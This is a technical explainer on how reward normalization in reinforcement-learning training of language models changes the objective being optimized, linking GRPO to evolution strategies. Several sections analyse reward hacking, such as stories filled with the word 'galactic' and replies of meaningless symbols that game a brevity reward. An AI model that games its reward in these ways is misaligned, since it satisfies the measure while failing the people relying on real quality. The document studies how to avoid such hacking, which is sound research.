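# How reward normalization changes what policy optimization optimizes

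## From reward scores to parameter updates

Reward normalization is a step in training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training code uses these scores to weight each response's contribution to the parameter update. Before computing the update, the code nearly always centers the scores, and often it also rescales, ranks or clips them. Engineers usually justify these operations as ways to reduce noise and keep training stable. Some do only that, but others also change which quantity training increases, and therefore how it treats responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

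The scorer is either a checker or a reward model. A checker marks a response right (1) or wrong (0), for instance by comparing a final math answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. A reward model is a second language model, usually trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. It can score any response, including fiction or advice that no program can verify.

### One training step

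Researchers call the model in training the policy, because for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. A training step begins when the policy produces a group of G responses to the same prompt, commonly 8 or 16 of them. The checker or reward model scores each one. From the scores the code computes an advantage for every response. A positive advantage makes the response likelier in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number means a larger change. The code then moves the parameters by a small multiple of

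(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ the i-th response, Aᵢ its advantage and π(yᵢ | x) the probability of that response under the policy. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, the direction in which a small change raises the log-probability fastest. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so one advantage governs the whole response, its good sentences and its bad ones alike.

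Most training code adds ratio clipping, which limits the gain from changing a token's probability within one update. Some also adds a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from that of a fixed reference model. The basic update can be derived without either.

### Where the formula comes from

The update descends from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its aim is to raise the expected reward for a prompt,

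J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y and R is the score. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many responses, and the scorer may be a test suite or a person, with no derivative to take. Williams got around both obstacles with an identity from elementary calculus, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, or equivalently ∇π = π ∇ log π. The parameters affect π and leave R alone, so

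∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The last expression is an average over responses that the policy produces, so sampling a group of responses and averaging R ∇ log π over them gives an unbiased estimate of ∇J. Unbiased means that the estimate is correct on average, though any single estimate may be noisy.

The noise can be severe. Suppose every response to some prompt scores between 100 and 101. Raw REINFORCE then pushes up every response it happens to sample, good or bad, with a weight of about 100, and the one-point difference that carries the information emerges only after many samples have canceled the rest. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the score. On average, the subtraction removes

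Σ π(y | x) b ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. This is because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. A well-chosen baseline also removes much of the variance in the gradient estimate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the same proof token by token, with a baseline that may also depend on the tokens already written.

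With a group of responses in hand, the obvious baseline is an average of the group's own scores. Three advantage formulas dominate current practice:

- Mean-centering: Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ, where μ is the mean of all G scores.
- Leave-one-out: Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the mean of the other G − 1 scores.
- Standardization: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s, where s is the standard deviation of the G scores.

Leave-one-out satisfies the condition on baselines exactly, since bᵢ leaves out the response that it judges. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) it appears as an unbiased estimator with less variance than plain REINFORCE. The group mean μ does not satisfy the condition, because rᵢ is one of the numbers in it. The damage turns out to be trivial, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, have the shortest proof. The sum of all the scores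 is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so μ = (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G, and hence

rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (rᵢ − bᵢ)

With eight responses per group, each response's mean-centered advantage is seven eighths of its leave-one-out advantage. If all prompts use the same group size, a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the difference.

*DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which standardizes the scores and divides each response's contribution by its length. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drops the division by s and the division by length, so it only subtracts the mean from the scores. Bay and Yearick point out that dividing the scores by s changes the objective, but subtracting the mean does not.

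### What a reward model's score means

A checker's mark has a plain meaning. A reward model's score has a stranger one, because of how engineers train the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Engineers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number r, and fit it to pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. The fit relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

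P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to that prompt therefore changes no probability and leaves the fit unchanged. This means a single score does not estimate the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point for readers who want to use such scores as confidence levels. Preference data record relative judgments, and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes a basic mismatch when GRPO treats them as correctness scores. Subtracting the group mean is at least harmless here, since it removes the constant offset that the data do not determine.

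The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.07 corresponds to a 51.7% chance, a gap of 0.6 to 65%, and a gap of 3.4 to 97%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model by assuming that the difference between two responses' scores follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a different bell-shaped curve would change the sizes of the gaps but mostly keep the order of the responses. The data also determine large gaps least precisely, because doubling a gap of 3.4 raises the predicted preference only from 97% to 99.9%, and few datasets could distinguish those two probabilities.

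Human judgments do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula closely either. It does not allow ties, it assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces helpfulness, safety and accuracy to one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists all of these as limitations, along with a tendency for longer responses to score higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. This seems about right, especially the word "local", because a response unlike anything in the training pairs still gets a score, even though no comparison in the data supports the size of that score.

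The order of the scores is the more reliable part of the signal, but it is also often wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on preferences derived from psychologists' annotations of counseling replies. The model agreed with the recorded preference on 78.5% of test pairs.

### Reward hacking

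The measured reward only approximates a response's intended quality, which is what the designers want from it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through its flaws without raising the intended quality. Some definitions are stricter and require the intended quality to fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical course in which score and quality rise together early in training. Continued optimization then moves the policy toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score.

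Baldo and colleagues observed this in short-story writing. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, with groups of 16 responses, against a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on an independent creative-writing benchmark, which they used to measure quality, rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. They only mean-centered the advantages, so the run followed the plain expected-reward gradient. Normalization did not create this hack and could at most have sped it up or slowed it down.

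Centering the rewards does not correct this flaw, because the flaw affects how responses to the same prompt score relative to each other. The same problem appeared in OpenAI's deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a spreading habit of creature metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin", the outputs with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Subtracting a baseline removes only what all the responses in a group have in common, so it would not remove this difference in scores.

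### Effective objectives

The expected REINFORCE update follows the gradient of J. Replacing R with another advantage may make the expected update follow the gradient of a different function. The effective objective of a training rule is the function, if one exists, whose gradient the expected update follows.

When each response is marked right or wrong, J is the success rate p, the probability that the policy's response is right. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that if a response's advantage depends only on its own mark and on how many of the other responses were right, training follows the gradient of some function h(p). Raw REINFORCE has h(p) = p, while standardization with large groups has an h(p) close to an arcsine curve. The choice of advantage, which engineers tend to present as a way to reduce variance, therefore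 also determines which h the training increases.

The general reason is the product rule. Suppose the code multiplies the gradient for a prompt by a weight w. If w is a fixed number, the update w∇J is the gradient of wJ, so the weight changes only how much the prompt counts. If w depends on the policy, the gradient of wJ is w∇J + J∇w, but the update contains only the first term, so it no longer follows the gradient of the rescaled reward. When w depends on the policy only through J, as it does with right-or-wrong marks, the update is still the gradient of H(J), for any H with H′(J) = w. When w can change while J stays the same, w∇J is generally not the gradient of any function.

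The standard deviation s is a troublesome weight because it depends on the responses the policy currently produces. Ranks also depend on the policy, since a story that places second in a weak group may place last once the policy improves. A baseline also changes with the policy, but the proof that its contribution averages to zero holds at every step.

How much this matters is debatable. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification. Every increasing h is maximized when all responses are correct, so a flexible enough model trained to the end would reach the same result under any of them. They see no reason to prefer another h to p itself. Their argument is fair when the checker is reliable, but weaker when the reward is flawed, because the designers do not want the policy to reach the maximum of a flawed reward.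 In the story-writing run, the best checkpoint came partway through. In such cases, it matters how fast the policy moves toward each kind of response during training, and the choice of advantage controls that speed.

### Two groups of eight

A small example shows how much the common transforms differ. In group A, a reward model scores seven honest responses 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and scores an eighth response, which exploits a flaw in the model, 5.0. In group B, the eight scores run from 1.00 to 1.07 in steps of 0.01. The standard deviations, computed by dividing by G inside the square root, are 1.24 in A and 0.023 in B. The last column replaces the scores with their ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to +1. Researchers in evolution strategies, a family of methods that perturb parameters at random and score the results, call this kind of transform fitness shaping.

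| Response | Raw score | Mean-centered | Standardized | Ranked on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exploit | 5.0 | +3.24 | +2.62 | +1 |
| A, best honest | 1.6 | −0.16 | −0.13 | +0.71 |
| A, middle honest | 1.3 | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| A, worst honest | 1.0 | −0.76 | −0.62 | −1 |
| B, top | 1.07 | +0.035 | +1.53 | +1 |
| B, second | 1.06 | +0.025 | +1.09 | +0.71 |
| B, bottom | 1.00 | −0.035 | −1.53 | −1 |

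In group A, the exploit raises the mean to 1.76, above every honest score. Mean-centering therefore gives all seven honest responses negative advantages, and the update makes only the exploit more likely. Standardization divides every advantage by 1.24, which leaves their signs and relative sizes unchanged. Ranking still puts the exploit first, but it also gives the three best honest responses positive advantages, which reduces the exploit's share of the total positive weight from 100% to 44%. The exploit would have the same rank whether it scored 1.7 or 500.

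Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 5.0 is accurate, which we can't determine from the scores alone. If the response was outstanding, ranking discards most of the evidence for it. The reason to use ranks in group A is the suspicion that a lone score far above the rest is more likely to be a reward model error than a sign of an exceptionally good response.

Group B has no outlier. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would prefer the top response to the bottom one only 51.7% of the time. Mean-centering keeps the advantages so small that the prompt barely moves the policy. Standardization multiplies them by 44. Ranking gives B the same advantages as A, even though B's reward differences imply much weaker preferences. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, both transforms turn noise into full-sized updates. If they reflect a slight but steady bias, say toward longer responses,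 both make the policy exploit it faster. The transforms help only if the small differences reflect real differences in quality, as they might late in training, when all the responses are good and the remaining improvements are small.

Both prompts also contribute to updates of the same parameters, so their relative weight matters. Compared with mean-centering, standardization gives B's advantages 54 times as much weight as A's, and this ratio changes with the policy. If the policy stopped producing the exploit, the standard deviation in A would fall to 0.2, and the multiplier on honest responses to A would rise from 0.81 to 5.

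Group A has an outlier, so it needs a rule that discounts the size of reward gaps, while group B is a near-tie and needs a rule that keeps small gaps small. Ranking works for A but inflates the gaps in B. Mean-centering keeps B's gaps small but lets the outlier dominate A. Standardization leaves the exploit as the only response in A with a positive advantage and still inflates the gaps in B, so none of the three is the best choice for both groups.

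## Ranked fitness in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies search for good parameters without using derivatives of the score. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers in this field were replacing scores with ranks years before anyone trained large language models by reinforcement learning, and they also worked out how this changes the objective. An early evolution strategy scores a batch of candidate solutions, keeps the best ones and mutates them slightly to produce the next batch. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes natural evolution strategies (NES), which keep a probability distribution over parameters instead of a set of survivors and update it toward higher expected scores.

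### One update, step by step

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version of NES to train neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. It keeps one parameter vector θ and repeats four steps:

1. Perturb. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ from a standard normal distribution and form n candidates θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise.
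2. Score. Run each candidate on the task and record its total score Fᵢ, which the field calls its fitness.
3. Weight. Give each candidate a weight, either Fᵢ itself or some transform of it.
4. Recombine. Add the noise vectors together in proportion to their weights and take a small step: θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

The recombination step uses the same estimator as REINFORCE. A candidate z = θ + σε comes from a normal distribution centered on θ, whose log-density is −‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The term Fᵢεᵢ/σ is therefore Fᵢ ∇ log p(zᵢ), a score times the gradient of a log-probability, as in REINFORCE. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (Sun, Schaul and colleagues, 2009) shows that the argument about baselines also carries over.

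REINFORCE samples every token, so the log-probability gradient of a T-token response is a sum of T terms, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to T. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per candidate, so the length of the task does not add to that part of the variance. Salimans and colleagues recommend evolution strategies for long tasks in which early actions have lasting effects. An evolution strategy also has a different objective from REINFORCE. With raw scores, it raises the average score of the perturbed candidates around θ, which is a smoothed version of the score at θ.

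### Ranks as weights

NES does not use the raw scores in its third step. Wierstra and colleagues sort the λ candidates from best to worst and give the k-th best the weight

u_k = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log k) / Σⱼ max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log j) − 1/λ

They call these weights utilities. With eight candidates, the best receives +0.369, the next three receive +0.156, +0.032 and −0.057, and the last four receive −0.125 each. The formula closely follows one from CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its noise. Sun and colleagues used a simpler transform that rises linearly over the better half of the population and is zero for the rest.

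These weights limit how much an extreme score can count, but they still heavily favor the top-ranked candidate. In a group of eight, the best candidate gets 66% of the total positive weight under the logarithmic utilities, compared with 44% under evenly spaced ranks. So the exploit in the earlier group of eight would have kept more of its influence under NES's own utilities than under evenly spaced ranks.

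The main reason for using ranks is invariance. Any increasing transformation of the score preserves the order of the candidates, and therefore the update. For example, *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) notes that a rank-based method optimizes a function f, its cube f³, and f multiplied by |f|^(−2/3) in exactly the same way. Good performance on one function then extends to every function with the same ordering. The drawback is that the method ignores the size of differences between scores, which an increasing transformation can change arbitrarily.

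Ranking is also used to limit the effect of extreme scores. Sun and colleagues argue that when scores fluctuate wildly, a few extreme values distort the gradient, which can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking removes the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training. However, an outlier at the top still gets the largest weight, so ranking doesn't remove its influence entirely.

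In the experience of Wierstra and colleagues, the exact utilities hardly affect performance, as long as they depend only on rank and increase from worst to best.

### The objective behind ranked updates

The early derivations of NES started from the gradient of the expected score and added ranks afterward as a practical fix. This left open what the ranked update optimizes. Ollivier and colleagues answered the question with information-geometric optimization (IGO), a framework that covers NES, a version of CMA-ES and several other algorithms.

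Their paper minimizes a cost. For a score that training should raise, the definitions become the following. Let q(x) be the probability that a fresh draw from the current distribution scores higher than x, so a candidate with q(x) = 0.1 sits at the edge of the top tenth. The selection scheme w is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never increases, and the designer fixes it in advance. The quantile rewriting of the score is

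W_θ(x) = w(q(x))

When many candidates share a score, they occupy a range of quantiles, and each receives the average of w over that range. Evenly spaced ranks from −1 to +1 correspond to w(q) = 1 − 2q. A scheme that counts only the top quarter has w(q) = 1 up to q = 0.25 and w(q) = 0 beyond it.

At step t, IGO moves the parameters along the gradient of

E over x drawn from P_θ of W_θₜ(x)

where P_θ is the distribution with parameters θ, and θₜ are the current parameters. The gradient acts on the distribution that produces the candidates, while W stays frozen at its current form. IGO uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves and not by how far the parameters move.

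The algorithm has only N samples, so it estimates each quantile from the sample ranks. Theorem 6 of the paper proves that as N grows, this ranked update converges with probability 1 to the gradient step on the expected W. The proof needs more than the law of large numbers because each weight depends on the whole sample. With large populations, NES and CMA-ES therefore follow the gradient of the expected quantile rewriting, not of the expected score. The proof gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good, and Ollivier and colleagues suspect that a guarantee would need more samples than people normally use.

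W has to stay frozen during the step for a simple reason. The quantile of a random draw within its own distribution is always uniform between 0 and 1. However good the candidates become, a tenth of them land in their own top tenth. The expectation of W_θ under P_θ is therefore always

∫₀¹ w(q) dq

whatever the scores and the parameters. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so a method that tried to increase this quantity directly would never move. IGO instead raises the expectation of the old W under the new distribution, then recomputes W and starts again. Candidates that counted as good before the step count for less after it, because the competition has improved.

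The target therefore moves with the policy, and in general there is no fixed function behind it. A case with three possible scores is enough to show this. Let a be the probability of the lowest score and c the probability of the highest, and take w(q) = 1 − q, which is evenly spaced ranks up to scale. Averaging over ties gives the lowest score a weight of a/2, the middle one (1 + a − c)/2 and the highest 1 − c/2. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, the expected update simplifies to

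−((1 − c)/2) ∇a + ((1 − a)/2) ∇c

If this were the gradient of a function h(a, c), the derivative of its first coefficient with respect to c would equal the derivative of its second coefficient with respect to a. But the former is +1/2 and the latter is −1/2, so the ranked update has no effective objective wherever the parameters can change a and c independently. With only two possible scores, the update does have an objective. The weights of right and wrong answers then differ by exactly 1/2 at every success rate p, so the update is ½∇p, half the ordinary gradient of the success rate.

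Because W changes during the search, a better score under W need not mean real progress. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, point out that a new distribution can score better than the previous one under the old W but worse under the new W. Some other measure is needed to show that the search is improving.

Suppose a selection scheme has a cutoff, so that w gives weight 1 to the top fraction q of candidates and 0 to the rest. By Proposition 7 in the IGO paper, the threshold score for that top fraction never falls during training. This threshold is a quantile of the current policy's scores, so with a cutoff at one half, the median score improves. A draw from the current policy reaches the threshold with probability q. The update raises that probability, so more than a fraction q of the new draws reach the old threshold, and the new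 threshold must be at least as high.

The proposition that a cutoff on ranks improves a quantile of the scores assumes an infinite population and infinitely small steps. Akimoto and Ollivier extended it to steps of ordinary size, but only for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal, and only in one particular parametrization. They also proved that each such step raises the expected score if the weights are proportional to non-negative raw scores.

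Small populations change the selection scheme. Akimoto and Ollivier note that the average update from a small population matches the infinite-population update for a different w. For example, if only the best of eight candidates receives weight, a candidate at quantile q receives it with probability (1 − q)⁷, the chance that none of the other seven is better, so the sharp cutoff at q = 1/8 becomes a smooth curve. Weights that are evenly spaced by rank remain linear in q, because the expected number of better candidates is proportional to q.

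### When ranks and averages disagree

So far each candidate has had one fixed score, but often a candidate's score varies between trials, for instance because the cards differ in each game. The appendix of the IGO paper treats this randomness as a hidden seed, so a score depends on both the candidate and the seed. The algorithm ranks the observed scores, and in a large population each candidate receives its average weight over all seeds. Noise still matters in the limit, because averaging generally reduces the difference in weight between good and bad candidates.

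Ollivier and colleagues also consider a variant that evaluates each candidate several times, averages its quantiles, and then applies w to the average. The two versions agree when w is a straight line, but not in general. Neither version averages the scores before comparing them, so a ranked method can prefer a strategy with a much lower mean score.

Suppose a safe strategy always scores 1, and a gamble scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 4, but the safe strategy outscores it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the policy currently chooses each with probability one half and cannot control whether a gamble pays off. Then 20% of the scores are 10, 50% are 1 and 30% are 0. The table shows the weights that different rules assign to these scores in a large population, shifted to average zero.

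| Rule | Weight of a 10 | Weight of a 1 | Weight of a 0 | Gamble's average weight | Strategy that becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus mean | +7.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 | Gamble |
| Evenly spaced ranks | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | Safe |
| Top half counts | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Safe |
| Top quarter counts | +0.75 | −0.15 | −0.25 | +0.15 | Gamble |
| NES utilities | +2.83 | −0.53 | −1.00 | +0.53 | Gamble |

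Evenly spaced ranks favor the safe strategy by the same margin at any mix of the two strategies. Training with them moves the policy toward never gambling, which lowers the mean score from 2.5 to 1. With a cutoff, the result depends on the fraction of samples the designer keeps. The gamble succeeds 40% of the time, so a cutoff narrower than the top 40% makes gambling more likely and a wider one makes it less likely, again at any mix. This agrees with the quantile result, since a policy that always gambles has a median score of 0 and a 75th percentile of 10, while both are 1 for a policy that always plays safe.

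The logarithmic utilities of NES give first place so much weight that they also favor the gamble. Two reasonable choices of utilities lead to opposite strategies here, so the advice that the exact utilities hardly matter does not hold when outcomes are random.

As with the 5.0 in the earlier group of eight, the better choice depends on whether the 10 is accurate. If it is, evenly spaced ranks lose three quarters of the attainable score. If it isn't, they move the policy away from an exploit that the mean would reinforce, but only because this exploit fails more often than it works. Suppose another exploit scored 1.01 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its mean would be about 0.61, below the safe strategy's 1, but it would win 60% of the comparisons, so evenly spaced ranks would make it more likely. Evenly spaced ranks therefore protect against rare, large errors but increase the influence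 of small, frequent ones.

### Evolution strategies applied to language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every parameter in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30 perturbed models. They standardized the 30 scores instead of rank-transforming them. Each perturbed model always chose its most probable next token, so all the variation between candidates came from the parameter noise. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the method brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 66.8% accuracy. GRPO reached 54.2% with groups of 8 and 52.8% with groups of 30.

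A second experiment tested for reward hacking. The researchers trained the same Qwen model to answer questions briefly, with a reward that compared only the length of a response with the length of the shortest correct answer. The reward did not check whether the response was correct or even contained words. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations. Models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was absent or had a weight of 0.01, but they did not hack it at weights of 0.0167 and 0.0464. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty, did not hack the reward in any reported run.

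Weak optimization does not explain the difference, because the stronger of the two evolution strategy settings reached a mean reward of 0.919, against 0.911 for the best GRPO setting. Its KL divergence from the original model was about half as large, 0.81 against 1.59, and its rewards varied much less between runs. The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from one model, one deliberately crude reward and four runs per setting.

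Ranking cannot be the cause either, since Qiu and colleagues did not rank. Standardization is an unlikely cause, because GRPO standardizes too. However, the evolution strategy standardizes one overall score per perturbed model, while GRPO standardizes the scores of individual responses to a single prompt. Qiu and colleagues did not vary the normalization in either method, so their results don't rule out that this difference contributed.

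The researchers' own explanations concern the parameter noise. First, GRPO samples at every token, which gives it many chances to find and reinforce a single hacking token, such as a meaningless symbol that ends the response. Second, an evolution strategy optimizes a neighborhood of models, so a hack that works for one exact set of parameters but fails for most nearby ones will have a low average score. The researchers present the underlying mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

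Part of the second explanation has mathematical support. Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026), in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, studied the blurred objective on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose best point lies in a sharp dip next to a broad, slightly worse valley. As the noise grew, the optimum of the blurred objective moved away from the true best point and into the valley. Averaging over parameter noise thus discourages solutions that depend on precise parameter values. This would hurt a fragile hack, but it would hurt a fragile good solution just as much, and it gives no protection from a hack that survives perturbation, as a habit of writing longer answers easily could.

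Parameter noise is the more plausible explanation of the conciseness result. Confirming it would require comparing raw, standardized and ranked scores on the same flawed reward under both kinds of noise, which nobody reports here.

Normalization mattered a great deal in very small populations. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used pairs of opposite perturbations, θ + σε and θ − σε, and took the difference between their scores as the advantage of direction ε. With two pairs (four perturbed models), standardizing turns the larger advantage into +1 and the smaller into −1, regardless of the gap between them. A lead of one correct answer therefore produces as large an update as a lead of ten.

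The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TREC, a question-classification task. The reward was the share of correct answers in a batch of 16 questions, and each run lasted 200 iterations. With standardization, accuracy collapsed toward zero in all six combinations of model and task. With raw advantages, no run collapsed, and accuracy improved in every combination except the smallest model on GSM8K, where it held steady.

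Cho and Han attribute the collapse to the lost magnitudes. Standardization turns small differences into full-sized steps, as in the earlier group of near-ties. A lack of signal does not explain the collapse. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each pair had about a 19% chance of a tie, so both pairs tied in only about 3.6% of updates.

This account seems right, although the comparison changed more than one thing. Standardization here also subtracts the mean of the two advantages. If both directions improve the model, the weaker one gets a weight of −1, and the update moves away from it. Cho and Han kept the learning rate at 0.001 in both conditions. Advantages that are multiples of 1/16 usually become much larger after standardization, so part of the damage may have come from steps that were too big. A lower learning rate might have delayed the collapse, but it could not have restored the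 lost information about the size of the advantages.

### From one population to many prompts

Part of this theory applies directly to language models. IGO allows any set of candidates, including discrete ones, so the responses to a single prompt can replace the perturbed parameter vectors. With a large enough group, an update that depends only on ranks follows the gradient of the expected W for that prompt. The quantile result for infinitely small steps also holds for the ordinary gradient, because a step along it raises the probability of the current top fraction. The result for finite steps does not carry over, because a neural network's distribution over responses is not an exponential family in the required parametrization. Groups of 8 or 16 responses are also much smaller than the populations the theorems assume.

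The larger difference is that an evolution strategy has one population and one objective. It adds up each perturbed model's scores from all the tasks, then ranks the models by their totals. Language model training usually has thousands of prompts, each with its own group of responses, so a rank transform acts before the prompts are combined. Suppose model X scores 5 points higher than model Y on one prompt and 0.1 points lower on each of nine others. X's total is 4.1 points higher, so an evolution strategy ranks X above Y. Ranking them separately on each prompt puts X behind Y on nine of the ten.

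Ranking within each prompt suits reward models because increasing transformations of the scores don't change the ranks, even if the transformation differs between prompts. It therefore removes the arbitrary offset that preference data leave in each prompt's scores. Ranking candidates by their total scores also removes these offsets if every candidate answers the same prompts, but prompts whose scores spread over a wider range still have more influence on the total.

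Separate groups also weaken the guarantee of improvement. One population with a cutoff has a single threshold that can only rise, whereas many prompts each have their own threshold, and all of these depend on the same parameters. A small enough step raises the probability of landing in the current top fraction on average across prompts, but it can lower that probability for some of them. Gains on easy prompts can then outweigh losses on hard ones, and no single quantile is guaranteed to improve during training.

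## Dividing by the standard deviation when answers are right or wrong

When every score is 0 or 1, the mean of the scores determines their standard deviation. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a large group has a mean score of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). We can use this relation to derive the exact objective that standardization optimizes.

### The arcsine objective

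With mean-centering, the expected update for a prompt follows ∇p. Standardization also divides by the standard deviation, so in a large group the expected update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of the function of p whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)), namely 2 arcsin √p:

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Across a set of prompts, mean-centering raises the average success rate p, and standardization raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* equivalently describes GRPO as leave-one-out training applied to this transformed success rate.

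The derivative is the weight the rule gives a small gain in p. Mean-centering weights all gains equally. Under standardization, the weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.01, and it rises symmetrically toward p = 1. Raising one prompt's success rate from 0% to 5% adds 4.5 times as much to the arcsine objective as raising another's from 47.5% to 52.5%.

A weight of 10 does not mean that the hardest prompts move the policy most. Let g₊ be the average log-probability gradient of right responses and g₋ that of wrong ones. Then

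∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

so ∇p itself shrinks near the extremes. Mean-centering multiplies the contrast g₊ − g₋ by 0.25 at p = 0.5 and by 0.0099 at p = 0.01, a ratio of 25. Standardization multiplies it by the square roots, 0.5 and 0.0995, a ratio of 5. If the contrasts are about the same size, an evenly split prompt still has the largest influence under both rules.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to stabilize variance. A success rate estimated from n responses has variance p(1 − p)/n, which depends on p, but twice the arcsine of the estimate's square root has variance close to 1/n unless p is near 0 or 1. This may explain why standardization works, but *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* leaves a formal link between stable variance and stable optimization as an open problem.

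### Other divisors and their objectives

Davis and Recht give a recipe for finding the effective objective of other divisors. Suppose m of the other G − 1 responses are right, and the rule gives the remaining response an advantage of bₘ if it is right and aₘ if it is wrong. For fixed m, its expected contribution is

bₘ Σ_right ∇π + aₘ Σ_wrong ∇π = (bₘ − aₘ) ∇p

because the probabilities of right and wrong responses sum to 1, which makes the second sum equal to −∇p. The other responses are independent draws, so m follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives the derivative of the effective objective h:

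h′(p) = Σₘ (bₘ − aₘ) C(G − 1, m) pᵐ (1 − p)^(G−1−m)

where C(G − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m responses out of G − 1. Only the gap between the two advantages matters. With mean-centering, a right response gets 1 − (m + 1)/G and a wrong one gets −m/G, so the gap is (G − 1)/G for every m. Mean-centering therefore follows the success rate exactly, even in a group of two. With standardization the gap varies with m, and h approaches the arcsine only as groups grow. Training code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves h back toward p.

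The same method applies to rejection sampling, which discards wrong responses and averages the gradients of the right ones. Its objective is close to log p, and is exactly log p if the code keeps sampling responses to each prompt until it has a fixed number of right ones. Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

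*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides the centered scores by the group mean, so the advantage is (rᵢ − μ)/μ. It also aims at log p, and its derivation starts from the series

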